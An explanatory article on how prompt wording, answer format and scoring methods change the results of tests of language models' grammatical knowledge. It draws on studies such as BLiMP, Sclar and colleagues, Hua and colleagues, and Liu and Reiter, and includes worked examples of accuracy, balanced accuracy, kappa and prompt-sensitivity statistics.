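# How prompt wording and format affect tests of what language models know about language

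## What it means to test linguistic knowledge by asking

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Linguists and computer scientists test these models to find out what they have learned about language. They often ask about linguistic properties, which are features of a word or sentence that a linguist can label, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a word is a noun or a verb. The simplest test is to type a question about a property and read the reply. This requires no programming and works on commercial models whose internal workings outsiders can't see. But the result can change with the wording of the question, the form of answer it requests, and the rule for marking the answer right or wrong. The text a user gives a model is called a prompt, and prompt sensitivity is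 a change in the model's answers or accuracy when the prompt changes but the task stays the same.

### One sentence, five tests

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" to explain why agreement between subject and verb makes a good test. The plural verb "are" agrees with "keys", but the singular noun "cabinet" stands between them. A program that matched each verb to the nearest noun would write "is". Linzen and colleagues call such nouns agreement attractors. A model that reliably chooses the right verb form despite them has probably learned something about the structure of sentences.

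The most direct test measures the model's word probabilities without asking it a question. The researcher gives the model the opening words "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. If "are" gets 6% and "is" gets 2%, the model passes. The other 92% goes to words such as "were" or "in" and does not affect the result.

The same comparison works on whole sentences. A model's probability for a sequence of words, the string probability, is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it. The numbers get very small, so researchers usually add logarithms instead:

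log P(w₁ … wₙ) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The comparison sentence would be "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one acceptable and the other not.

A researcher can also show the model a whole sentence and ask whether it is grammatical. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) asked "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?" and requested a Yes or No. One such item proves little, because some models tend to give the same answer whatever the sentence (response bias), and a model that always answers yes will get the keys sentence right. The researcher also has to ask the same question about the ungrammatical version.

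Or the prompt can show both versions, with the letters A and B, and ask which is better. This is a forced choice. It removes the pull towards yes, but a model may favour whichever option comes first, so Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, ran every pair in both orders and counted the model as correct if

log P("A" | good sentence is A) + log P("B" | good sentence is B)

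was larger than

log P("B" | good sentence is A) + log P("A" | good sentence is B)

Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 90% when A is the good sentence and 70% when B is, with the remainder going to "B". Its written answer would be "A" both times, which is right once and wrong once. Pasternak's rule multiplies the probabilities of the two correct answers (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27) and those of the two incorrect answers (0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07), and the model passes because the first product is larger. The verdicts differ because they come from different scoring methods, which are rules for turning a model's probabilities or text into a right or wrong answer, and neither verdict is a mistake.

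The remaining tests require an analysis. The question "What is the subject of 'are'?" has two defensible answers, "keys" and "the keys to the cabinet". Linzen and colleagues use "the subject" as shorthand for its head word, but in many grammars the subject is the whole phrase. Which answer is scored as correct depends on the reference label, the human annotation that the researcher compares it with. A part-of-speech test requires a tag for every word, such as determiner, plural noun or preposition, and involves even more conventions. Some tag sets class "are" in this sentence as a verb and others as an auxiliary, so a model can give a sensible analysis and still be marked wrong.

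### What the question demands besides grammar

Each of these tests except the probability comparisons uses a metalinguistic prompt, one that asks the model a question about a piece of language. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) counts both tagging a sentence and judging its grammaticality as metalinguistic tasks, although tagging calls for formal notation and a grammaticality question for ordinary words. Even a question about the next word can be metalinguistic. Hu and Levy compare giving the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" with giving it a prompt that quotes those words and asks what word is most likely to come next. A model that did the task perfectly would give "are" the same probability in both cases, and likewise "is", but a real model may not. The questions above are also zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contains instructions but no solved examples.

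People's knowledge of their own language is mostly implicit. Schneider and Anastasopoulos point out that five-year-olds form regular plurals without knowing the word "noun", or presumably the concept. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about models in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* A model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical" could have learned as much about sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical. A metalinguistic prompt therefore tests knowledge of the agreement rule together with understanding of a technical term and the ability to answer questions.

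A model's ability to answer questions depends a good deal on its training. A base model has learned only to predict text, and may well continue a question with another question. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions. Researchers tend to choose models that suit their test. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, study probabilities and internal states, and use only base models because instruction tuning alters the probabilities of the next word. Pasternak, who compares prompts with probabilities, uses seventeen models, all instruction-tuned. When two such studies disagree, the reason may be the difference in models rather than in method.

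### Grammatical, acceptable, probable

Grammaticality is conformity to the rules of a language. Acceptability is what speakers report when they judge a sentence, and, as Hu and colleagues note, it depends on how plausible the meaning is as well as on the form. Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is grammatical nonsense. Whether people call it acceptable may depend on what they take "acceptable" to mean. Prompts can be ambiguous in the same way. "Is this sentence grammatical?" and "Is this a good sentence?" can lead to different judgements, even though they look like paraphrases.

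Probability is a separate matter again. Wang and colleagues cite "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which breaks the agreement rule but is a slip that people often make. It is almost certainly likelier to turn up than a long, grammatical sentence about a key too rusted to fit its keyhole. Hu and colleagues formalise the reason. They treat a string s as the expression of some message m, which the speaker puts into words either according to the grammar (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). Summing over all messages and both values of g gives

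P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

An improbable message lowers a sentence's probability even if the sentence is grammatical. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge"; messages about one moon are much more common than messages about several. In a well-made minimal pair, both sentences express nearly the same message, so the message's probability, P(m), has little effect on the comparison and most of the difference comes from grammar. The linguist Evelina Leivada and colleagues have objected that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. That is true, and a yes/no prompt puts the model in the same position.

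### Two meanings of "probing"

Researchers often describe this work as probing a model, but "probing" originally meant training a classifier. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews that procedure. The researcher runs sentences through a trained model, records the numbers it computes internally at some layer, and trains a second, usually small program, called a trained probe, to predict a linguistic property from them. A probe for part-of-speech tags, for example, would take the internal state for "keys" and have to output "plural noun". Wang and colleagues trained a probe on 50,000 ordinary sentences and on damaged copies, with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On test sets with human judgements, it distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than string probability did.

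Prompt-based probing usually involves no training. The researcher asks the model a question and treats its output as the result. Other methods train a separate probe, which can learn the task itself and make the model appear to have knowledge it lacks. Even when the probe has not done this, its success does not establish that the model uses the information when it produces text. Prompting removes the need for a trained probe, but it can underestimate what the model knows, because a model that cannot follow the question will fail regardless of what it has learned about grammar.

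In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) measured how much a trained probe can learn by itself by testing a copy of GPT-2 with random parameters, which could contain no knowledge of English. The probe still tagged 48% of words correctly, while their prompting method got 13%, the same score as giving every word the most common tag. On the real GPT-2, both methods reached 94%. However, the prompt was not zero-shot. Hand-written instructions worked poorly on GPT-2, so Li and colleagues trained a string of 200 artificial tokens to place before each item, and some of the knowledge the method appeared to extract may have come from that training. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) treats prompting separately, in a survey of benchmarks that leaves out work on internal states.

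### What can change in a prompt

Even a short prompt about the keys sentence has many parts that a researcher can vary.

| Part of the prompt | One version | A variant |
|---|---|---|
| Task wording | Is this a good English sentence? | Tell me whether this is a good English sentence. |
| Technical terms | Name the subject of "are". | Name the word that "are" agrees with. |
| Role | none | You are a helpful writing assistant. |
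| Position of the item | sentence after the question | sentence before the question |
| Answer options | Yes or No | A or B, with both versions of the sentence |
| Output format | running text | one word and its tag per line |
| Definitions | none | a list of the permitted tags, with explanations |
| Examples | none | another sentence with its tags filled in |

Some of these changes, such as paraphrasing the question or moving the sentence from the end of the prompt to the beginning, give the model no new information about English or about what the researcher wants. If the answers change anyway, the cause is how the model processes the prompt, and a score from a single wording is an unreliable measure of its linguistic knowledge.

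Other changes to the prompt add information, such as a definition, a tag list or a solved example, that can supply the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. Suppose a model mislabels "to" but labels it correctly once the prompt lists and explains the tags. The model may already have had the category and lacked only the researcher's name for it, or it may have applied a rule it had just read. The higher score is consistent with both explanations. Describing a prompt as "zero-shot" doesn't tell readers much about how much information it supplies, because a prompt with a page of definitions is still zero-shot if it contains no solved example.

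It is sometimes hard to tell whether a new prompt only rewords the old one or also adds information. Replacing "the subject" with "the word that 'are' agrees with" gives the model half a definition and indicates that the answer should be a single word. The format instruction "Answer in one word" also rules out "the keys to the cabinet". A forced choice shows the model the rival sentence, which, as Pasternak suggests, makes it clearer what the judgement is about. One way to check for added information is to ask whether a person would learn anything from the new prompt that the old one left out.

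### BLiMP and the usual scores

Many studies take their sentences from BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) covers 67 grammatical contrasts in English, sorted into 12 groups, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each contrast. One pair that tests agreement is "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". In the original procedure, a model scores a point when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. When people did the same task, the majority choice matched the benchmark's labels 96.4% of the time and individual choices matched 88.6% of the time, so a perfect score would be better than a typical person's.

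A program generated BLiMP's sentences from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises them for their low structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had already addressed the implausibility, arguing that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so the difference in probability still reflects grammar. This defence is weaker when a researcher turns BLiMP into yes/no questions, because the model then sees one sentence at a time and may reject it for its odd meaning.

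Accuracy is the share of answers that match the reference labels. On minimal pairs it is easy to read, because guessing gives 50%. Sets of single sentences are often lopsided. Suppose a researcher asks a yes/no question about 100 sentences, 80 of them grammatical according to the labels, and gets these answers:

| Reference label | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical (80) | 76 | 4 |
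| Ungrammatical (20) | 14 | 6 |

Accuracy is (76 + 6) / 100 = 82%. That sounds respectable, but a model that said yes to everything would score 80%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of correct answers in each class, as computed by *sklearn.metrics.balanced_accuracy_score* in the Python library scikit-learn. Here the model gets 76 of the 80 grammatical sentences right (95%) and 6 of the 20 ungrammatical ones (30%), so its balanced accuracy is 62.5%. A model that said yes to every sentence would score 50%.

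Cohen's kappa, which researchers also use to compare two human annotators, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model answers yes for 90% of the sentences, and 80% are labeled grammatical. If its answers were unrelated to the labels, the two would agree in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. The observed agreement is 82%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

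Opitz (2024) shows in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that kappa depends on how common each class is, while balanced accuracy (called macro recall in the paper) does not. If the same model kept its accuracies of 95% and 30% on the two classes in a set of 50 grammatical and 50 ungrammatical sentences, its balanced accuracy would stay at 62.5% but its kappa would fall to 0.25. So kappas from test sets with different proportions of grammatical sentences are not directly comparable.

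## Experiments that reword the question and keep the task the same

Accuracy, balanced accuracy and kappa describe a model's answers to one prompt. To measure how much the prompt's wording matters, researchers write several versions that ask for the same thing, test the model on the same items with each version, and compare the results.

### Measuring the effect of wording

In an invented example, a researcher writes five paraphrases of a yes/no question about grammaticality and tests a model with each one on the same 200 sentences. The model scores 71%, 78%, 80%, 83% and 88%, an average of 80%.

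The simplest measure of prompt sensitivity is the gap between the best prompt and the worst, which is 17 points here. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, call this the performance spread. It depends on only two of the prompts, and testing more prompts can only widen it or leave it unchanged. Sclar and colleagues estimated that testing 20 versions of a prompt instead of 10 would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Spreads are therefore hard to compare between studies that used different numbers of prompts.

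The standard deviation uses every prompt and has no such tendency to grow. For k prompts with accuracies a₁ … aₖ and mean ā, it is

s = √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² / (k − 1) )

In the example, the scores differ from the mean by −9, −2, 0, 3 and 8 points. The squares of these differences add up to 158. Dividing that by 4 gives 39.5, and the square root of 39.5 is about 6.3 points.

If the five paraphrases were a random sample of the wordings the researcher might have chosen, the standard error of their mean accuracy would be 6.3 / √5, or 2.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction, based on the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. This puts the model's average accuracy over all such wordings at 80%, plus or minus about 7.8 points. Researchers seldom choose paraphrases at random, so this interval is a rough guide.

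A researcher who uses one prompt can report only the sampling error that comes from testing 200 sentences out of all those that could have been in the test. For a score of 80%, this error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), which also happens to be 2.8 points. It doesn't include the effect of wording, and in the example a change of wording typically moves the score more than twice as much as a change of sentences would. With 20,000 sentences, the sampling error would fall to 0.3 points, but the score would still depend on which paraphrase the researcher used.

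For the same reason, a single prompt can't rank two models that are close together. Here is the invented model again, with an equally invented rival:

| Paraphrase | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 80 | −9 |
| 2 | 78 | 74 | +4 |
| 3 | 80 | 82 | −2 |
| 4 | 83 | 79 | +4 |
| 5 | 88 | 80 | +8 |
| Mean | 80 | 79 | +1 |

A researcher who used only the first paraphrase would report that B is clearly better, and one who used only the fifth would report the opposite. Giving both models the same prompt does not prevent this, because the effect of wording cancels only if both models react to it in the same way. The five differences between the models have a standard deviation of 6.6 points, so a lead of 4 points under one wording is very weak evidence that one model is better.

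A researcher can test more paraphrases without asking more questions. Suppose the total is fixed at 1,000 questions. Testing one paraphrase on 1,000 sentences gives a total standard error of about 6.4 points, nearly all of it from the wording. Testing five paraphrases on the same 200 sentences reduces the error to 4.0 points, and testing twenty paraphrases, each on a different 50 sentences, reduces it to 1.9.

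To find out how a prompt change affects individual items, a researcher has to count the share whose answers flip, because none of these figures shows it. On a test of 200 sentences, two prompts that both score 80% might fail on the same 40 sentences or on two separate sets of 40. In the second case, 80 answers change between right and wrong. USC Viterbi's *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question* (2024) describes an experiment in which adding a single space at the beginning or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of 11,000 predictions.

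The invented numbers are realistic. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) used 20 equivalent prompts that asked models to sort questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person or a place. For one group of these prompts, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 73.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points and a range from 62.8% to 80.8%. Running one prompt many times would not have revealed this variation. On a gene-ranking task, *When Stability Fails* (2026) found that two similar prompts each gave very stable results over repeated runs but disagreed with each other, though the prompts also differed slightly in emphasis.

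### Layout and grammar in older models

Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts: the capitalization and punctuation of labels such as "Answer", the spacing and line breaks between parts, and the numbering of options. They tested 10 random layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using prompts with one or five solved examples. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest, on Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76.

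Some of these gaps came from tiny changes. In a task that asks what kind of stereotype a passage contains, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. In another task, writing the labels in lower case instead of capitals raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%. A model might score about 4.3% by giving the same rare label to nearly every passage, so response bias is a more plausible cause of the low score than ignorance of stereotypes.

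A layout that worked well for one model often worked badly for another, so the choice of layout could change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one layout, the other led by at least 2 points under a second layout 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. The usual significance test accounts only for variation from the sampling of items, so it can support opposite conclusions under different layouts.

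In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) changed the words and grammar of the instruction rather than its layout. They wrote 550 prompts by hand, in parallel sets that differed in only one feature. For example, "Do you find this movie review positive?" had counterparts in another mood ("Tell me if you find this movie review positive"), in the passive voice, in the past and future tense, with seven modal verbs, and with "review" replaced by "appraisal", "commentary", "critique" or "evaluation". The tasks were judging sentiment, answering questions, and inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). None of them required the models to analyse the linguistic structure that varied in the prompts.

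All the prompts were zero-shot, and five models answered 500 items from each dataset. On short movie reviews, the base model OPT 30b averaged 82.3% when the prompt used "may" and 66.0% when it used "might". The model scored 80.8% when the prompt called the text a review and 64.3% when it called the text a commentary. Questions and orders usually worked better than statements, but neither was reliably better than the other.

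Leidinger and colleagues found that accuracy was unrelated to the length of the prompt, to how common or ambiguous its words were, and to its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is for the model. They had expected simple, familiar wording to do best. On longer movie reviews, OPT-IML 30b scored 89.9% with present-tense prompts, the most common kind in instruction tuning, and 96.1% with past-tense prompts. So researchers can't protect a test from these effects by choosing the plainest wording.

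Some of these prompts are odd as questions. For example, "Might you find this movie review positive?" does not literally ask for an opinion of the review. A person would still see what to do, because the answer options follow, but the prompts that change the modal verb are looser paraphrases than those that swap in a synonym. On the short reviews, LLaMA 30b scored 83.2% with no instruction, almost exactly its average with the questions. When a model does about as well without the instruction, its score is weak evidence of how well it understood the instruction.

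### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that crude marking produces much of this variation. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and marked most of the answers twice. The first round used common automatic methods, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer options or searching the output for an expected pattern. The second used another language model to check, given the question, whether the reply matched the correct answer.

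On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy for Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the first method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the second, it averaged 90% with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ranking of the models also varied less between templates. Hua and colleagues computed the rank correlation between each pair of templates, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order. For the four models they could mark both ways, the average correlation was 0.30 under the first method and 0.92 under the second.

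The templates help to explain the size of this difference. One asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", and others number the options instead of lettering them. A scorer that compares only the probabilities of the option labels as the next token will miss the answer of a model that is about to write "I have chosen". A judge model avoids this because it reads the whole reply. A judge is not essential, though, since on the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the automatic scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, the average rank correlation was 0.96 with either method.

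The argument also applies to older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised mean accuracy from 37% to 56%. Some of the large effects reported in 2023 may therefore be partly artefacts of the scoring method. Sclar and colleagues scored most of their results by comparing option probabilities, a method that Hua and colleagues criticise, though nobody has re-marked those results with a judge. Sclar and colleagues also compared two automatic methods and got different results. A single small change of layout moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases when they matched the beginning of the output against the expected answer, and in 11% when they ranked the options by probability.

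Even with better marking, some results changed with the template. Three students checked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the reply was right every time or wrong every time, which Hua and colleagues cite as evidence that templates matter little. For the other 27%, at least one template changed the result. GPT-4.1-mini's 88% consistency on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, must also have come mostly from wrong answers, because in another study the same model got only about 16% of such questions right.

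A judge model also works from a prompt, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats the wording of that prompt as another source of variation. In a small example from Hua and colleagues' figures, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a standard deviation of 0.5 points on ARC-Challenge when a GPT model marked its answers, and 2.0 points when Gemini itself did.

For questions about grammar, the scoring argument matters most when the reply is free text, such as an explanation or a list of tags. It matters less when every version of the prompt asks for one word and the model gives one, because a scorer has little to misread.

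### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, studied how paraphrasing affects results on individual questions. They paraphrased factual and mathematical questions from four benchmarks, discarded paraphrases that automatic checks flagged as changing the meaning, and gave the rest to 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family. They ran the models with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points.

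Average accuracy can stay almost the same even when results on many individual questions change. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 52.3% on the original questions and 52.7% when Faghih and colleagues took its most frequent result across all the wordings of each question. Yet the original result (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the most frequent one for 16.5% of the questions, with gains and losses almost cancelling out. For 30.8% of the questions, the model's results were not the same under every wording.

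Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, produced about 20 rewordings of each problem. They defined a model's worst-case accuracy as the share of problems it got right in every version, and its best-case accuracy as the share it got right in at least one. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K as originally worded, but its worst-case accuracy was 38.2% and its best-case accuracy was 99.2%.

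A worst-case score as low as 38.2% is compatible with a small average effect. A model with a 95% chance of getting each version right, independently of the others, would get all 21 right only 34% of the time. Many of the rewordings also go beyond paraphrase. Some add a persona, such as an artist arranging books in a studio, and others break a problem into a string of smaller questions. Thakur and colleagues used language models to write the rewordings, check them and mark the answers, and did not compare the results with human judgement. With other models in those roles, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%.

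Rewording also helped weak models and hurt strong ones, largely because a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points but can lose far more.

Best-case accuracy needs particular care in tests of grammar. Both research teams treat a correct answer to any wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge. This is reasonable for an open question, such as how thick a row of books is, because a lucky guess is unlikely. With a yes/no question, a model guessing at random would get at least one of five wordings right 97% of the time.

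Another difference is that both studies reworded the items themselves. In a test of grammaticality, the item is the sentence being judged, and paraphrasing it would produce a different item. A linguist can reword only the instruction around it, as Leidinger and colleagues did, so the flip rates from factual and mathematical questions do not directly apply to grammaticality tests.

Evidence on models from 2026 comes from a task even less related to knowledge of language. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of the organisms that models invent for other planets, and repeats the test with five rewordings of the request. The mean score of Mistral Large 4 ranged from 5.2 to 8.0 out of 10, depending on the wording. Each mean rests on only ten responses, and wording can affect the response to an open-ended request more than the answer to a question with one right answer. Still, the result indicates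 that a 2026 model can be sensitive to a paraphrase.

Rewording changes the ranking of models in the invented table, but whether it does so in real experiments seems to vary with the models and tasks tested. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, with 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test instances, in which rewording changed the ranking. Faghih and colleagues cite another, by Lunardi and colleagues, in which paraphrasing benchmark questions lowered scores but left the ranking largely intact. Rewording may change the order of two models with similar scores, but probably not if the gap between them is wide.

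### Rewording questions about language

Fewer experiments have varied the wording of questions about language itself. Behzad, Zeldes and Schneider (2024), in *To Ask LLMs about English Grammaticality, Prompt Them in a Different Language*, translated the question but kept the test sentences in English. They paired 250 sentences by learners of English, each containing one error, with corrected versions. The model had to choose which sentence was "more grammatical and native-like". The prompts contained four solved examples.

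| Language of the question | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| German | 80.0% | 75.2% |
| Russian | 76.0% | 77.6% |
| Ukrainian | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| Korean | 74.8% | 72.0% |

Both models did worst when the question was in English, although they were trained mostly on English. A question in German or Ukrainian contains no extra information about English grammar, so the English result understated what the models could do. The third model, Aya, scored at or below chance (50%) in every language.

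With 250 pairs, the sampling error of each score is nearly 3 points. GPT-4's gain of 12 points is much larger than that. Llama's gain of 8 points is less certain, because German was the best of four alternatives and the best of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high. The translations are also not exact equivalents. The Korean question is about which sentence is more grammatical and natural, and does not mention native speakers.

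Behzad and colleagues suggest that heavy instruction tuning on English tasks has made models less likely to take an English prompt as a question about language, but they did not test this. They asked the two better models to explain some of their wrong choices, and both changed their answer in more than 60% of the 50 cases reviewed for each. Because they asked only about wrong choices, the experiment doesn't show how many correct answers the models would have changed if asked the same question.

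*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used three metalinguistic prompts to test inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all", which people draw more readily with some words than with others. All three prompts gave nearly the same accuracy in some settings, but in others the most complex prompt did much worse or slightly better. No prompt was consistently the best, much as Leidinger and colleagues had found with sentiment.

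The strongest evidence for small effects comes from *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm* (Liu and Reiter, 2026). It tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, on 148 grammatical phenomena from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, with eight sentence pairs for each. The models had to choose the more acceptable sentence in each pair, and each model judged every pair 50 times per prompt. The first prompt addressed the model as a linguist and gave long instructions. The second called it a participant in an experiment and was much shorter. The third split the second prompt between the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, and the user's message.

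Liu and Reiter grouped the phenomena into types, such as agreement and ellipsis, and measured how closely the spread of a model's accuracy over these types resembled that of human participants. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, is easy to picture. Put the model's accuracies in order from lowest to highest, do the same for the human ones, and average the gaps between the two lists. A distance of 0.01 is an average gap of one percentage point. Here are the gaps in points, with the model closest to the human results first:

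| Model | Linguist, long | Participant, short | Short, split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

No model's result changed by more than 1 point, and Llama was closest to the human results under every prompt. Assigning the role of linguist brought GPT-3.5 and Claude slightly closer to the human results and moved GPT-4o further away.

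The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o may be unreliable. The two models have identical figures under the second and third prompts, and identical correlations with human judgements under all three prompts in a separate table. The same data may have been entered for both. The results for the other three models are enough to support the same conclusion.

A more basic limitation is that this distance can't detect flips. Because it compares two ordered lists, it would not change if a model became worse at agreement and better at ellipsis by the same amount, as long as the ordered accuracies stayed the same. It also can't detect when one sentence pair within a type goes from right to wrong and another goes from wrong to right. Liu and Reiter showed that the overall profile was stable, but a linguist who wants to know whether a model accepts a particular construction would need the share of pairs whose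 usual answer changed with the prompt. That share would be easy to calculate from their 50 repetitions.

### Prompts that also explain the rule

Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Explain-then-Process*, deliberately gave the model being tested extra information, which the earlier prompts were meant to avoid. They had a strong model write an explanation of a grammatical rule, then placed it before the usual question about which of two sentences is more acceptable.

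One example involves the word "ever", which normally has to fall within the scope of a negative or restrictive word such as "only". "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" is acceptable, but "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes" isn't, because "only" is inside the relative clause and "ever" is outside it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the second sentence after reasoning about what the two sentences meant. When the prompt included an explanation of the rule, the model reasoned about the position of "only" and chose correctly.

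The main English test used 20 contrasts from BLiMP on which GPT-4o had scored 90% or less, with 50 pairs for each contrast. These are GPT-4o's averages, with explanations by OpenAI's o1:

| Prompt | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 78.0% |
| Question, with step-by-step reasoning | 84.9% |
| Explanation of an unrelated rule | 75.8% |
| Explanations of all the rules together | 77.8% |
| Explanation of the relevant rule | 89.7% |
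| Relevant explanation, with step-by-step reasoning | 92.7% |

The result for the unrelated explanation shows that the benefit did not come merely from adding text about grammar. When the prompt contained all the rules together, including the relevant explanation, the model did no better than with the bare question. So a good part of the benefit of the single explanation probably came from identifying which rule the pair was about, which the model has to work out for itself in an ordinary test of grammatical knowledge.

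Another model wrote the explanations given to GPT-4o, so we can't tell from GPT-4o's gain whether it already knew the rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 79.8% to 90.3% with explanations it had written itself, which is better evidence that a model needed only a reminder. However, the prompt for each explanation included sample sentences marked good and bad, and Sonnet could have inferred the rule from those.

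The wording of an explanation also mattered. On ellipsis, the omission of words that a listener can fill in, GPT-4o scored 70.3% with the question alone. With step-by-step reasoning and an explanation added, it scored 92.0% when o1 wrote the explanation and 59.3% when Sonnet did. Explanations for beginners worked better on average than explanations for experts (85.2% against 81.1% for GPT-4o), but for questions and other sentences with a displaced phrase, expert explanations worked better by 10 points. A test that supplies definitions therefore needs several versions of both the definitions and the question.

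### Why reported effects differ so much

| Study | What changed | Task | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | Layout | 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks | Median spread 7.5 points, largest 76 |
| Leidinger and colleagues | Grammar and synonyms | Sentiment, question answering, inference | Over 16 points between two modal verbs |
| Hua and colleagues | Instruction and answer format | Science questions, Gemma-2 | Standard deviation 28 points, or 0.5 with a judge |
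| Faghih and colleagues | Wording of the item | Facts and mathematics | Average usually moves 0–5 points; result changes for up to 23% of questions |
| Thakur and colleagues | Wording of the item, personas, structure | School mathematics, Phi-4 | 93.4% as worded, 38.2% if every version must be right |
| Behzad and colleagues | Language of the question | Choosing the better English sentence | Gains of up to 8 and 12 points |
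| Liu and Reiter | Role, length, division of the prompt | Choosing the more acceptable sentence | Average gap from human results moves by 1 point at most |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The spread of scores across many prompts, their standard deviation and the worst score would give very different figures for the same answers. Only item-by-item measures can detect changes in individual answers that cancel out in the overall score.

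The effect of rewording also depends on the task. In Hua and colleagues' human-marked sample, Gemma-2 answered three sets of multiple-choice questions under the same 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of questions had the same result under all 12, compared with only 52% on GPQA Diamond, which consists of very difficult science questions. When a model gives two answers nearly equal probability, a small change in the prompt can change which one it chooses. Liu and Reiter's models chose the expected sentence most of the time, so few of their cases were this close. Behzad and colleagues' models were wrong about a quarter of the time or more, so rewording could change more of their answers.

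Training also affects how much scores vary with wording. OPT-IML 30b is OPT 30b with further training on instructions, including some for the short movie reviews that Leidinger and colleagues used. On those reviews, OPT 30b scored between 66% and 83% depending on the modal verb in the prompt, while OPT-IML 30b scored between 92.3% and 92.9%. But on the longer reviews, which were also part of its training, OPT-IML 30b's score varied by 6 points with the tense of the prompt. The problem persists in newer models. In Faghih and colleagues' mathematics test, accuracy averaged over all wordings was 3.3 points below the original score for GPT-3.5 and 4.3 points below it for GPT-4.1.

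The distance between prompts is the hardest of these factors to measure, because it doesn't consistently match how different they look. In one of Sclar and colleagues' tasks, removing two colons changed accuracy by 78 points, while in Liu and Reiter's experiment, a new role and much shorter instructions hardly affected the overall results. Researchers therefore have to run both prompts to find out whether a model will treat them alike.

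## Experiments that change the form of the answer

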